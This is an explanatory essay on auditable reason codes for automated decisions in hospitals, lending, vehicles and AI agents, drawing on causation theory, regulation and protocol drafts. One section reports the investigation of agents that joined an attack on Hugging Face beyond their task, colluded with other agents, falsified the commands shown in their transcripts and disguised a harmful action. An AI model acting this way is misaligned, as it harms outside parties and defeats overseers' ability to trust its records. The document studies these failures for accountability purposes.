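# Auditable reason codes for AI decisions in safety-critical settings

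## What a reason code is and what would make it true

A reason code is an entry from a fixed, machine-readable list that gives the reason an automated system took or refused an action. A lender's software attaches one to a refused loan, and a hospital's software may attach one to a prescription it has stopped. AI agents, programs in which a language model picks actions and carries them out through other software, also record reason codes in their logs. Because the list is fixed, an auditor can count refusals of one kind, or compare this month's with last month's, without reading prose. The count is useful only if the codes are true, and a code can be true or false in more than one way.

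A rationale gives the same kind of information as a reason code, but in free text. It may accompany a code, or software may convert it into one. Any code or rationale the system produces is part of the decision record, the full log entry for one decision, which also includes the inputs, the versions of the model and rules in force, the action and the outcome. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) uses a typical set of fields in its design for AI agents that adjust wireless networks. When the component that carries out commands rejects one, it logs which attempt it rejected, a reason code, the conditions that the command violated and a digest (a short fingerprint of the data) of the network state it evaluated. A separate audit record stores the versions of the tools, model, policy and verifier.

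Most of these fields record what happened, and even that is easy to get wrong. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that calls a database, and a log that records the call but omits the query and the data returned. The log covers the action, but nobody can reconstruct the action from it. The paper therefore measures the share of relevant actions that appear in the record separately from whether the record keeps enough fields to reconstruct each one.

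A record may also establish what happened without establishing why. In one worked case from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), the mail gateway shows that an agent's email went out, the policy required a grant of permission, and the complete server log contains no grant. This evidence is enough to establish a breach, but it does not establish the agent's intent or who is responsible, and more entries of the same sort would not either.

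The distinction matters to the people a decision affects as well as to auditors. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, separates a "data explanation" (what information went into a decision) from a "rationale explanation" (why the decision came out as it did). A person can use the data explanation to object that the input was incorrect or irrelevant, and the rationale explanation to object that the reasoning was flawed.

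### Three origins

The rule or permission check that produces a verdict can also issue the reason code, which is then called a check-issued code. In the wireless design, each code corresponds to a way the executing component can end an attempt, such as out-of-date network state or a conflict with another action. Check-issued codes have the strongest warrant of any kind because the same part of the program makes the decision and writes the reason, provided the programmer connected the two correctly. However, they explain only the check's own decision. When a check refuses an agent's request, its code can explain the refusal but not why the agent made the request, because the check has no information about that.

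A scoring model combines many inputs into one number, and no line of the program says "refused because of X". So a second algorithm measures how much each input contributed to the score, and the inputs with the largest contributions become the reason codes, which are called calculated codes. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements US equal-credit law, requires a lender's reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). Whether a calculated code meets that standard depends partly on which numerical measure of faithfulness is used, and these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

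An AI model can also write the reason for its own action. It can do this with almost no effort and for any action, including those that no rule anticipates. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, argue that keeping such a rationale is not the same as keeping trustworthy evidence, since it can sound reasonable while referring to the wrong resource or omitting an external destination. In their design, the model fills in a reason-code field that carries no authority, and the server checks the verifiable parts of the model's account against facts it holds independently. A model that picks a code from a fixed list of forty is still supplying its own reason, just as it would be if it wrote a paragraph. Experiments have shown that language models can leave out factors that influenced their answers.

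### A held prescription

In an invented example with invented numbers, a doctor orders 1,000 mg of a drug. The hospital's prescribing software has a rule to hold any order for this drug above 500 mg if the patient's kidney filtration rate is under 30 ml a minute, because weak kidneys would let the drug build up. The patient's file shows a rate of 24. The software holds the order and logs the reason code RENAL_DOSE. At least four different things could have gone wrong.

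The laboratory may have swapped two samples, so that the patient's true figure is 85. The software still held the order because the file showed 24, so the code gives the correct cause even though the file is wrong.

In another case, the kidney figure of 24 is correct, but the kidney rule didn't cause the hold because it was switched off for maintenance. The order was held because the doctor's prescribing rights had lapsed overnight, which blocks all of that doctor's orders. It was logged as RENAL_DOSE because whoever wrote the logging routine made that the default code for any held order with a kidney figure under 30.

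Or suppose the kidney rule did fire, but the patient also has a recorded allergy to the drug. The allergy check would have held the order by itself, but the log has room for only one code.

Even if the figure is right and caused the hold, the hold could still be a mistake if the kidneys don't help clear this drug and someone put it on the list in error.

Four terms distinguish these codes. A code is accurate about the world if the facts behind it are true. It is faithful if it correctly identifies what caused the output. The action is justified if its cause was a good enough reason for it under the applicable clinical or legal standard. A code is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and all four of these codes may well be plausible.

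| What went wrong | Accurate about the world? | Faithful? | Hold justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped samples | No | Yes | Only on the false figure |
| Lapsed rights, default code | Yes | No | Yes, on another ground |
| Allergy as well | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Drug wrongly on the list | Yes, as to the kidney figure | Yes | No |

The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations comes from research on natural language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's output, and plausible when it convinces people. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction about reoffending with an explanation and wrongly believes that the explanation gives the model's real reasons.

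The default code in the hospital is of this kind. A pharmacist can catch the swapped samples by ordering a new test, and can recognise from training that the drug does not belong on the list. But the pharmacist cannot detect the default code by reading the entry, because the figure is correct and the reason makes medical sense. Jacovi and Goldberg make the general point that human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility rather than its faithfulness, since anyone who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

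Explanations can also improve people's work without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users trust the highlighted words more and perform better, even though the highlights have no connection with how the system reached its answer.

They also think that strictly faithful explanations will probably never be found, and ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. This seems too pessimistic for check-issued codes, because a log can record a two-condition rule exactly, but measuring degrees is sensible for the other kinds. Their warning against trusting "inherently interpretable" systems without verification applies to every kind. The hospital's default code, for example, looked check-issued even though no kidney check had issued it.

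A few months later, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) went back on part of this. They call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" because a faithful explanation can still mislead a reader who takes it to mean something else. They examined systems in which one component selects words from a text and a second classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the classifier sees nothing else. But the selecting component could determine the class first and encode it in the positions of the words it selects, for example at the beginning of the text for one class and at the end for another. To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the pattern of selected positions without the words. On a set of news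 articles, it predicted the systems' decisions with scores of about 35 to 42, where random guessing scores 25. They concede that this does not prove the systems use the signal, but the accepted definition of faithfulness does not rule it out.

A simpler version of this problem is that a reason code's name can mislead. If the check behind RENAL_DOSE also fires when the file contains no kidney figure, the code identifies the right check, but anyone who takes the name literally will misunderstand why it fired.

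### Changing the kidney figure

Jacovi and Goldberg's repair begins by redefining faithfulness as the accurate attribution of causes, so it depends on what a cause is. Many statisticians and philosophers tie causation to manipulation. On the theories surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, one thing causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second. An intervention test of the held prescription would run a copy of the software on a copy of the order, with the kidney figure changed from 24 to 90 and the drug, dose, allergy list, doctor's rights, rule version and clock left alone. If the hold disappears, the kidney figure was a cause.

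The change has to be "surgical", meaning that it may reach the effect only through the supposed cause. Suppose a clerk edits the figure in the live system, which also holds any order whose file changed within the last hour. The hold then stays because of the edit, even if the figure caused it originally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of the opposite error, in which an experimenter gives patients a useless drug and they recover because the act of giving it produces a placebo effect.

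Setting a value is also different from observing it. An auditor might find that most held orders belong to patients with low kidney figures. But those patients may be older and take more medicines, and a check for drug interactions may be holding their orders. In that case, changing only the kidney figure would not release the orders.

The replacement value matters too. With 28 in place of 24 the hold stays, since 28 is still under 30. So the effect of the kidney figure is always a difference between two settings in fixed circumstances $B$. If $H$ is 1 for a hold and 0 for none, it is

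$$H_{\text{do}(k=24),\,B} - H_{\text{do}(k=90),\,B}$$

where "do" marks a value that the tester sets. Here the difference is 1. With 28 as the second setting it is 0. "The kidney figure caused the hold" is therefore shorthand for "24 rather than 90 caused it".

All this assumes a system that always gives the same output for the same input. When chance affects the output, as it does when a language model samples its words, a single rerun is weak evidence. The philosopher David Lewis, whose work is the main subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), handled such cases by asking whether the effect would have been much less likely without the cause. In practice, the tester runs the system many times with the supposed cause and many times without it, then compares how often the effect occurs.

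### When there is more than one cause

Now suppose the patient also has the allergy and both checks run on every order. Let $K=1$ if the order fails the kidney check and $A=1$ if it fails the allergy check, so that $H = K \lor A$. Both are 1 here, so changing either one alone to 0 leaves the hold in place. A tester who changes one thing at a time will conclude that neither mattered, because the hold lifts only when both are 0. A doctor who reads RENAL_DOSE, halves the dose and resubmits will get a second hold because of the allergy. Philosophers call this kind of case symmetric overdetermination. Lewis thought that such cases produce no clear judgements and so make poor tests of a theory of causation.

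The kidney rule taken alone has the opposite structure. It holds an order only when the kidney figure is under 30 and the dose is above 500 mg. With no allergy on file, raising the figure to 90 lifts the hold, and so does cutting the dose to 400 mg. Both conditions pass the intervention test, so "the reason" is ambiguous. A kidney specialist would name the kidneys, and the doctor who can change the order would name the dose. People often pick out one cause among several in this way. If a gardener fails to water the flowers and they die, most people blame the gardener, although the flowers would also have lived if the Queen had watered them. Whoever writes a list of reason codes makes this selection in advance for every case.

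Formal theories of causation do not settle what would make a reason code true. Their standard example is a forest fire. In *Causes and Explanations* (2013), there are two lit matches, and either is enough to start the fire in the "disjunctive" version, while both are needed in the "conjunctive" one. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, amends the legal "but-for" test, under which the effect would not have occurred without the cause. His definition has three conditions. First, the cause and the effect must both have happened. Second, changing the cause must remove the effect, and the tester may hold other variables fixed while checking this, but only at their actual values. Third, no smaller part of the cause may meet the first two conditions on its own.

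Under this definition, no single change works for the prescription with an allergy, so the cause is the pair of failed checks, and the kidney check is only "part of a cause". For the kidney rule alone, the figure and the dose each count as a cause. *What caused what?* (2017) gives nearly the opposite results. In its account, the cause is the pair when both factors are necessary. When either factor suffices, the cause is one or the other, with no way to choose between them.

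Halpern's freezing does solve a related puzzle. Suppose the prescribing system stops at the first failed check, and the kidney check comes first, so the allergy check never runs. If the kidney figure is changed to 90, the allergy check runs and holds the order, so the simple test wrongly rules out the kidney figure as a cause. In Halpern's example, two children throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The remedy is to freeze what actually happened (Billy's rock did not hit; the allergy check did not fire) and only then change the suspected cause. The hold then disappears, which correctly identifies the kidney figure as a cause. The log entry would look the same whether the system stops at the first failure or runs every check, but at the level of checks, RENAL_DOSE names the whole cause of the hold in the first system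 and half of it in the second.

The meaning of a reason code can also be ambiguous. Shanklin and colleagues point out that an explanation that singles out certain inputs can mean either that the output depends on them or that they are enough to support it. In the prescription example, when the allergy is on file, the kidney figure and the dose are together enough for a hold, but the hold does not depend on them because the allergy would trigger it anyway. When there is no allergy, the hold depends on the kidney figure, but that figure is not enough without the dose. Unless the designers of the code list write down which meaning they intend, an auditor who changes the kidney figure and finds the hold still in place cannot tell whether the code was false.

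## The case for recording reasons as well as events

Suppose the hospital's prescribing software put 1,000 orders on hold last month, twice as many as in a typical month last spring. (These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier example.) The event log records the drug, the dose, the patient's figures and the time of each hold. A manager who wants to know why holds have doubled would have to go through the orders one by one. If each hold has a reason code, she can sort the holds by code in seconds and find that RENAL_DOSE accounts for 600 of them, up from 100, while the totals for the other codes haven't changed.

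Software can do the same counting without her. The hospital can set an alarm for any code whose daily total leaves its usual range, and the engineers who answer it know to start with the kidney rule, the laboratory feed that supplies its figures, and recent updates to either. In a plain event log, the fault would appear only as a rise in holds, and it might not appear at all if some other check fired less often that month.

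In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe a fault of this sort in AI agents they deployed at a US consumer credit business to verify applicants' identities. The agents retrieved an outdated policy from the lender's document store, so they kept demanding extra verification from customers who no longer needed it. Internal audit found the fault, and also found that the agents' tool calls had been logged but could not be matched to individual applicants' cases. Recording a reason code and the policy version with each demand would have let the lender count the affected customers directly.

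Reason codes also give the affected person something to dispute. A patient who learns only that the software held her prescription has little to challenge. If she learns that it did so because of her kidney test result, her doctor can reply that the laboratory swapped the samples. US credit law gives refused applicants a similar chance to object by requiring lenders to state their reasons.

Free text can also serve this purpose, but less reliably. Before the same lender introduced the agents, its employees reviewed cases across several systems and wrote unstructured notes. Only some of these notes let an auditor reconstruct what had led to a referral or rejection. In the new system, each agent produces structured output, and a coordinating agent assembles the recommendation and its reasons. Guda and colleagues report that an internal review accepted the result as documentation for refusals,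 which is evidence that the reasons were present and usable, but not that they were true.

### When a false reason is worse than none

Someone could accept all of this and still prefer to record only events, because an investigator can rerun any decision later as an intervention test if the log keeps the inputs and software versions. A reason recorded at the time has not been tested this way, and it adds another entry that could be wrong.

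For simple rules, this argument is nearly right. The kidney rule always gives the same result for the same input, so the hospital could rerun last month's 1,000 orders overnight and regenerate every code. The rerun would also expose the faulty default code from the earlier example.

A false reason code can do more harm than a blank. A pharmacist who sees a hold with no reason will probably ask someone about it. If the order was held because the doctor's prescribing rights had lapsed, but the recorded code is RENAL_DOSE, the pharmacist has no reason to ask and nobody looks at the lapsed rights. A false code can also lose engineers more time than a blank, since they may rewrite a rule that was working.

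How much damage false codes do depends on what people use them for. Let $n_k$ be the number of holds that the kidney rule really caused, $n_o$ the number with other causes, and $e$ the share of those others that the log wrongly puts down to the kidneys. The log then shows

$$n_k + e\,n_o$$

kidney holds. With 300 real ones, 700 others and an error share of 0.2, it shows 440, of which 140 are false. A manager watching for changes may not suffer from this. If the error share and the number of other holds stay level, a rise of 200 in real kidney holds still appears as a rise of 200. But nearly a third of the patients whose record shows a kidney hold have been given the wrong ground to contest. And if a software update pushes the error share to 0.4, the alarm goes off although the kidney rule has done nothing new.

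The same difficulty arises when people pick reasons from a list. When a doctor overrides a drug alert, the prescribing system may ask for a reason from a short menu, such as "patient has tolerated this drug before". If a reviewer checks the patient's chart and finds that the patient never took the drug, the code is inaccurate, but it may still be faithful, because the doctor may have misremembered and acted on the mistake. If the chart confirms the code, the doctor may still have clicked it only because it was the fastest way to close the window. An error rate from chart review therefore measures how often the codes are inaccurate, not how often they are unfaithful.

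Replay requires the same model, the same inputs and the same state of every outside system involved in the decision, and an AI agent may use many. Investigators can also use it only to answer questions they have already thought to ask. The manager with 600 kidney holds did not suspect the kidney rule until she saw the count. Event records and replay therefore seem sufficient for investigating a known case in a system that someone can rerun, but much less useful for noticing that something needs investigating.

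### Flight recorders and vehicle recorders

Aviation is the best precedent for doing without recorded reasons. Investigators work out the cause of a crash from a flight data recorder, which stores many measurements every second, including altitude, airspeed and the positions of the controls. A second recorder keeps the sound in the cockpit. It sometimes captures reasons because pilots discuss what they are doing, though they do this to help them fly the aircraft rather than to explain themselves to a later inquiry.

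Event data recorders in cars follow the same pattern. The rules for them on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, define entries such as whether the anti-lock brakes were acting, whether the airbag warning lamp was on, and the sideways change in speed, all of which are states. The rules require a reason only when a sensor was not operating because it had failed. The recorder must then store the failure, which explains a gap in the data but not anything the car did.

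Automated driving makes the recorder more important because there may be no driver who can give an account. *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE, notes that the driving system could hold the only direct record of a collision. According to Doherty's *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (2021), the working group that drafts United Nations recorder rules wants the system's status and failures recorded so that investigators can use this evidence to establish the cause of a crash.

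*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies this to systems that keep a car in its lane, at up to 130 km/h, without further input from the driver. It requires a recorder that shows how the system and the driver interacted. For each "occurrence", the recorder stores a flag for the type, a reason where one applies, a date and a time. When the system demands that the driver take over, for example, the reason shows whether the cause was a planned event, such as a motorway exit, or an unplanned one, such as roadworks or missing lane markings.

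Regulation 157 requires some reasons to be stored as check-issued codes, which means the software that triggers the takeover demand also supplies the reason for it. These codes mostly explain why control passed between the car and the driver. To learn why the software chose one path along the lane over another, an investigator would need the sensor data and the software.

The regulation has stricter requirements for preserving the entries than for explaining the driving. In ordinary passenger cars, the data must survive impacts as severe as those in the UN's crash tests. Investigators must be able to read it without the main power supply, and the manufacturer must protect it against manipulation, including erasure. If the car also has an event data recorder, the flags and reasons from at least the last 30 seconds before a crash trigger must be retrievable alongside the recorder's measurements.

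Later UN guidance covers only events and states. According to the *DSSAD guidance document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, recorders should log timed events such as activation, departures from the system's design conditions, and fallback responses. They should also record continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors around the time of a collision. According to minutes on the site, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that people could use the data to settle liability, but that this was not its primary purpose. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group has since moved the guidance into annexes of a broader regulation on automated driving.

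These recorders support the view that recording events is enough, but only for systems that engineers understand as well as they understand aircraft and brakes. Engineers know how an aircraft responds to its controls, so they can work out what happened next from a control position and an airspeed. No comparable theory lets an investigator work out from the recorded inputs why a large neural network produced an output.

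### What European law requires

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness. Article 12 says that these systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. As Guda and colleagues summarise it, the logs must make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose, and must help people identify risks and monitor the system both after it goes on the market and in daily use. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must keep the logs for at least six months.

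Article 12 does not require records to include the reasons for a decision. It sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from physical features such as the face. Those contents are the period of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result, all of which are events or states.

Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than a critical infrastructure system, and the decision affects a person legally or in a similarly significant way. If that person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain from the organisation a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

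That is a duty to explain a decision on request, not to record a reason when the decision is made, so an organisation could write the explanation months later. The duty also covers the organisation's decision, in which the model's output may be one of several elements, so it doesn't clearly require an account of what inside the model produced the output. An organisation could log events exactly as Article 12 requires, keep the logs for six months, and then receive a request that it can no longer answer from its records. Recording reasons at the time is the obvious protection, but the Act leaves that choice to the organisation.

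A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties. Guda and colleagues give the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026. High-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028. Article 86 depends on the Annex III list, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

Researchers, officials and developers who met in Singapore in May 2026 went further than the Act in their voluntary guidance for AI agents. Under its principle of auditability, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions as well as its actions. The guidance recommends that developers log reasoning traces alongside inputs, tool calls and outcomes. These traces should cover how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

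The last of these is a causal claim, and an agent's own text can't establish it. An agent may write that it relied on a certain document when it would have acted the same way without that document. Under the Singapore guidance, checks for drift in an agent's behaviour should run independently of the agent and not rely on its own reporting. It would make sense to treat reasoning traces with the same caution.

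### Judging the reason offered

One defense of recorded reasons doesn't require them to be faithful. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) start from a political science definition of accountability as a relationship in which an actor explains and justifies its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, that can ask questions and pass judgment. The forum can't observe the actor's thinking, so it judges the explanation it receives. Nguyen and colleagues apply this standard to AI systems, treating them as "proxy actors" in an audit without claiming that they bear moral responsibility. They argue that a rationale composed after the fact is still useful because it reveals the priorities the system acts on and lets an auditor connect a harmful action to the system's training data.

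The researchers tested the second part on three open models of 9 to 12 billion parameters. They further trained one version of each model on everyday rules about fairness and cheating as people had written them, and another on inverted rules that favoured self-interest. They then presented the models with dilemmas, such as whether to reveal that executives had interfered in an appointment. Two of the researchers sorted 180 rationales per model into four fixed categories without knowing which version had produced each one. Their agreement ranged from 0.77 to 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

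With no special instructions, the original version of one model, LLaMA, cited safety rules in 40% of cases and moral principles in another 40%. The version with inverted training cited self-interest in 85%. Each combination of version and instructions had only about 20 texts. Still, the coded reasons changed when the researchers changed the training, which makes this a kind of intervention test. It shows that counts of model-written reasons can reveal a difference in training, but not that any particular rationale correctly identifies what caused the action recorded with it.

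When the researchers added a prompt that stressed honesty and fairness, all three versions of LLaMA gave moral principles as their reason in every coded case. An auditor who read only those rationales would have found no trace of the inverted training. The evidence from vocabulary is also mixed. Frequencies of selected keywords in the training data and the outputs correlated strongly, at 0.81 to 0.90 for the inverted versions. But when the researchers ranked the phrases that best separated the two kinds of training, the ranking in the outputs was roughly the reverse of the ranking in the training data.

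Nguyen and colleagues also found evidence against relying on the reasons a system gives. When a system gives clear, consistent reasons for a harmful action, the action is harder to challenge and people are more likely to accept it than when vague or contradictory reasons signal that something is wrong. In their tests, 63% of the responses from LLaMA's inverted version broke the reference norm while remaining internally consistent, compared with 8% for the original. The exact figures are open to some doubt because they come from an AI judge, and a second AI judge agreed with it only weakly (0.25 on the same kind of scale) about whether the stated rule matched the action.

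The accountability argument seems right for cases where an organisation, such as a hospital or a lender, gives a reason for its decision. The affected person can challenge that reason, and the organisation can't easily swap it for a better one later. This works even if someone composed the reason after the decision. But the forum in the original definition can also cross-examine a human official over weeks, compare the answers with those of other witnesses and punish a lie. These powers have no good equivalent for a model, because asking it further questions may only produce more text of uncertain faithfulness. So the organisation has to answer for the decision, and its answer is more valuable if it has checked the model's.

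An engineer who adjusts a system based on a reason that didn't cause the fault leaves the fault in place, even if a court would have accepted that reason.

### Motive in the Hugging Face investigation

An incident in July 2026 put investigators in this position on a large scale. About 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a test of hacking skill joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an attempt to find out what the agents had done and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI examining some 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, which included each agent's chain of thought, the text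 a model generates before it answers or acts. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

The investigators concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers. Other evidence fits this reading. The agents had already found a way to produce the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its answer improperly. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put that check into use.

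If that is correct, one cause of the attack was a false belief, and the incident is a very strong case for recording reasoning. No event log could have recorded the belief, because there was no such check to leave a trace. Someone reading only a log of actions could naturally have guessed that the aim was to steal the answers.

The recorded events were also less trustworthy than the agents' chains of thought in one respect. Some agents learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and the investigators found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The ones they found were small, obvious trials, but they can't rule out subtler ones. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their chains of thought. The investigators aren't sure why, but they raise the possibility that the agents never learned to worry about who reads that text because OpenAI tries to avoid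 training on it.

Replay could not have settled the question either, because the investigators could not query the experimental model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model after the incident and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several limits on how far their account can be trusted. Most of the transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to other AI agents, whose judgment they call significantly worse than a human researcher's. These readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had given a harmful action an innocent-looking description, and the reader's summary did not make clear that this was deception. The investigators worry that their picture of the agents' reasoning is too charitable as a result.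 They also could not rule out that the analysing model, which had itself supplied about 5% of the attackers, misled them on purpose. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, but the investigators state that it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions except where they say so.

"Seemed primarily motivated by" is therefore a fair and well-supported inference about what the agents were trying to do. It helps explain the incident to the public and to the company that was attacked, but it provides only part of the information needed to fix the problem.

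Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. According to the investigators, they joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were inclined to help their "peers". One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some circumstances, which might explain why they were inclined to help. The test probably contributed as well. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and an agent given an impossible task has a strong incentive to look for a way round it. Each explanation suggests a different remedy. Repeating the rules to the agents would probably achieve little, because they had already recognised that they were breaking them.

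The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for a separate inquiry, which would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the root causes. Investigators can't answer either question from transcripts alone. To find out whether the training in collaboration mattered, they would have to train a version of the model without it, give that version the same impossible tasks and see whether it still joined in.

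## How reason codes are produced and stored for AI agents

An AI agent acts by calling tools. It sends a request to another program, which makes a payment, edits a record or runs a command. A developer can add software that intercepts each request, checks it and logs a reason code for the verdict. The agent can also attach its own reason, so the decision record can hold two reasons for one tool call.

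No adopted standard specifies how to write or store either of them. Some of the proposals from 2026 are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews it. An individual's draft has no endorsement from the IETF, and the words "Standards Track" on its first page indicate only the status its author hopes it will reach.

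### One payment through a decision point

*The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), an individual draft now in its third version, divides control of an agent's actions between two programs. The decision point holds the policy, the budgets and the log. The enforcement point sits wherever the action happens, for example in a wrapper around the payment tool, and must not act until the decision point permits it. A list of permitted tools would not be enough, because an agent allowed to make one payment can try to make a second, and the list does not record what the agent has already spent.

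In the draft's example, an agent tries to pay €40 to a supplier. The enforcement point sends a request containing an identifier, the type of action, the payee and amount, a timestamp, a field naming a language model as the source, and the free-text rationale "user asked to settle invoice 8841".

The decision point first checks the kill switch, a global stop that no policy entry can override. It refuses any type of action for which it has no policy. It also checks whether the amount is within its limits and the remaining budget, whether the action can be reversed, and whether policy requires a person's approval. Saha lets implementers rearrange the checks under two conditions. The decision point must check the limits before requesting approval, so that nobody has to consider a payment that policy already forbids. It must also check every relevant budget before reserving money from any of them.

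The answer contains one of six verdicts and exactly one reason code from a list of twelve. Vendors can add their own codes under a prefix.

| Code | What the check found | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `passed` | The request satisfies every check | Permit |
| `observe` | The action only reads data | Proceed freely |
| `kill_switch` | The global stop is on | Refuse |
| `default_deny` | No policy covers this type of action | Refuse |
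| `bounds` | A parameter is outside its limits | Refuse |
| `budget_exhausted` | A budget of money or quantity has run out | Refuse |
| `rate_exhausted` | Too many actions in the time window | Refuse |
| `malformed` | The request is unreadable or invalid | Refuse |
| `tier_confirm` | Policy requires a person's approval | Ask a person |
| `effect_floor` | This class of effect needs stricter treatment | Ask a person |
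| `no_compensating_command` | Nothing can reverse the action | Ask a person |
| `dry_run` | The action is in rehearsal | Simulate at most |

The €40 payment passes. The decision point reserves the money, writes the verdict and the code `passed` to durable storage, and only then sends a permit. The enforcement point makes the payment and sends back exactly one report, giving the outcome as success, failure, timeout or not attempted. "Timeout" means the enforcement point sent the payment order but never learned whether the money moved. If the enforcement point crashes halfway, the log contains a permit with no result, so an investigator knows where to look.

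For a transfer of €4,000, policy lets the agent act automatically within a budget, but a separate rule for that class of effect requires a person's approval. The decision point therefore requests approval, gives the code `effect_floor`, and records both the normal level of autonomy and the stricter one. Once a person approves, the enforcement point submits a new request that cites the approval. The decision point runs its checks again, because someone may have engaged the kill switch in the meantime.

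### How much the code explains

Like other codes issued by checks, these can accurately explain the verdict if the programmer built the checks correctly. Saha also requires the log to keep what an auditor would need to rederive the verdict, including the request, the policy version and the state of the budgets and approvals at the time.

The draft's reference software shows how a badly built check can produce a misleading reason code. The protocol writes amounts of money as text, such as "40.00", to avoid rounding errors. At the time of the September draft, the software's numeric limits rejected amounts written this way, including the €40 in the draft's example. If the software logs that refusal as `bounds`, the code identifies the right check, but readers will conclude that €40 was too much.

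Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, found a similar fault in a prototype that decides which actions policy allows. Chernov translated rules from a public library for Kubernetes, a system that runs packaged programs called containers, and compared the prototype's verdicts with the library's published ones. They agreed in 37 of 42 cases on the first run. All five disagreements involved exemptions, because the prototype could not exempt one container from a rule while applying the rule to the others. After a repair, all 42 verdicts agreed. Chernov notes that inspection had not revealed the fault. In any of those five cases, a refusal could correctly identify the check that fired even though that check did not express the policy.

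Even with perfect checks, a code explains only what the decision point did. The €40 payment went through with the code `passed`, and it would have had the same code if the agent had proposed it because of a forged invoice or an instruction hidden in an email. Almost every action that an agent completes through the checks is coded `passed` or `observe`, so reason codes are informative mainly about what the agent failed to do. The only field in the request that addresses why the agent wanted to pay is the rationale, which the model usually writes. Saha keeps it in the log but forbids the decision point to use it, on the principle that "the initiator must gain nothing by saying the right words".

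Recording only one code can hide another failure, as with the prescription that failed both the kidney check and the allergy check. Suppose a payment exceeds its limit after the day's budget has run out. If the log records only `bounds`, an agent that resubmits with a smaller amount will be refused again because no budget is left.

Hidden failures affect counts too. The draft requires two decision points with identical inputs to reach the same verdict, but it does not clearly require them to give the same code when several checks fail. A software update that reorders the checks could therefore raise the count of `bounds` and lower the count of `budget_exhausted` even if the agents' behavior stayed the same. Anyone comparing logs across versions of the draft would also have to translate old codes, because the first version had separate codes for daily and monthly limits in euros, which the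 current list merges into `budget_exhausted`.

### Recording the alternatives

A fuller record would include the options the software rejected as well as the one it chose. In Chernov's design, the software considers several ways to reach a goal, removes those that policy forbids, ranks the rest and picks one. It then stores a "decision artifact" that lists the candidates, the reason for each rejection and the grounds for the choice.

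Chernov compared these artifacts with the log of an ordinary admission controller, which accepts or rejects one proposed object at a time. The test was whether each record alone contained the answers to six questions an auditor might ask. On average, the artifacts contained answers to 6.0 of the six questions and the admission logs to 2.0. The logs showed whether the controller had admitted the request and, if not, why. They did not show which option had served the request, what else the software had considered, whether a compliant alternative existed, or whether an auditor could reproduce the decision.

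The scores make this result look stronger than it is. Chernov wrote the questions, and two of them concern alternatives that an admission controller never receives. The auditability test covered only ten decisions, each a choice between a compliant and a non-compliant version of the same object, and the paper acknowledges that the evaluation is small. The paper shows that software that compares options can store the comparison, but it does not test whether auditors reach better conclusions with that record.

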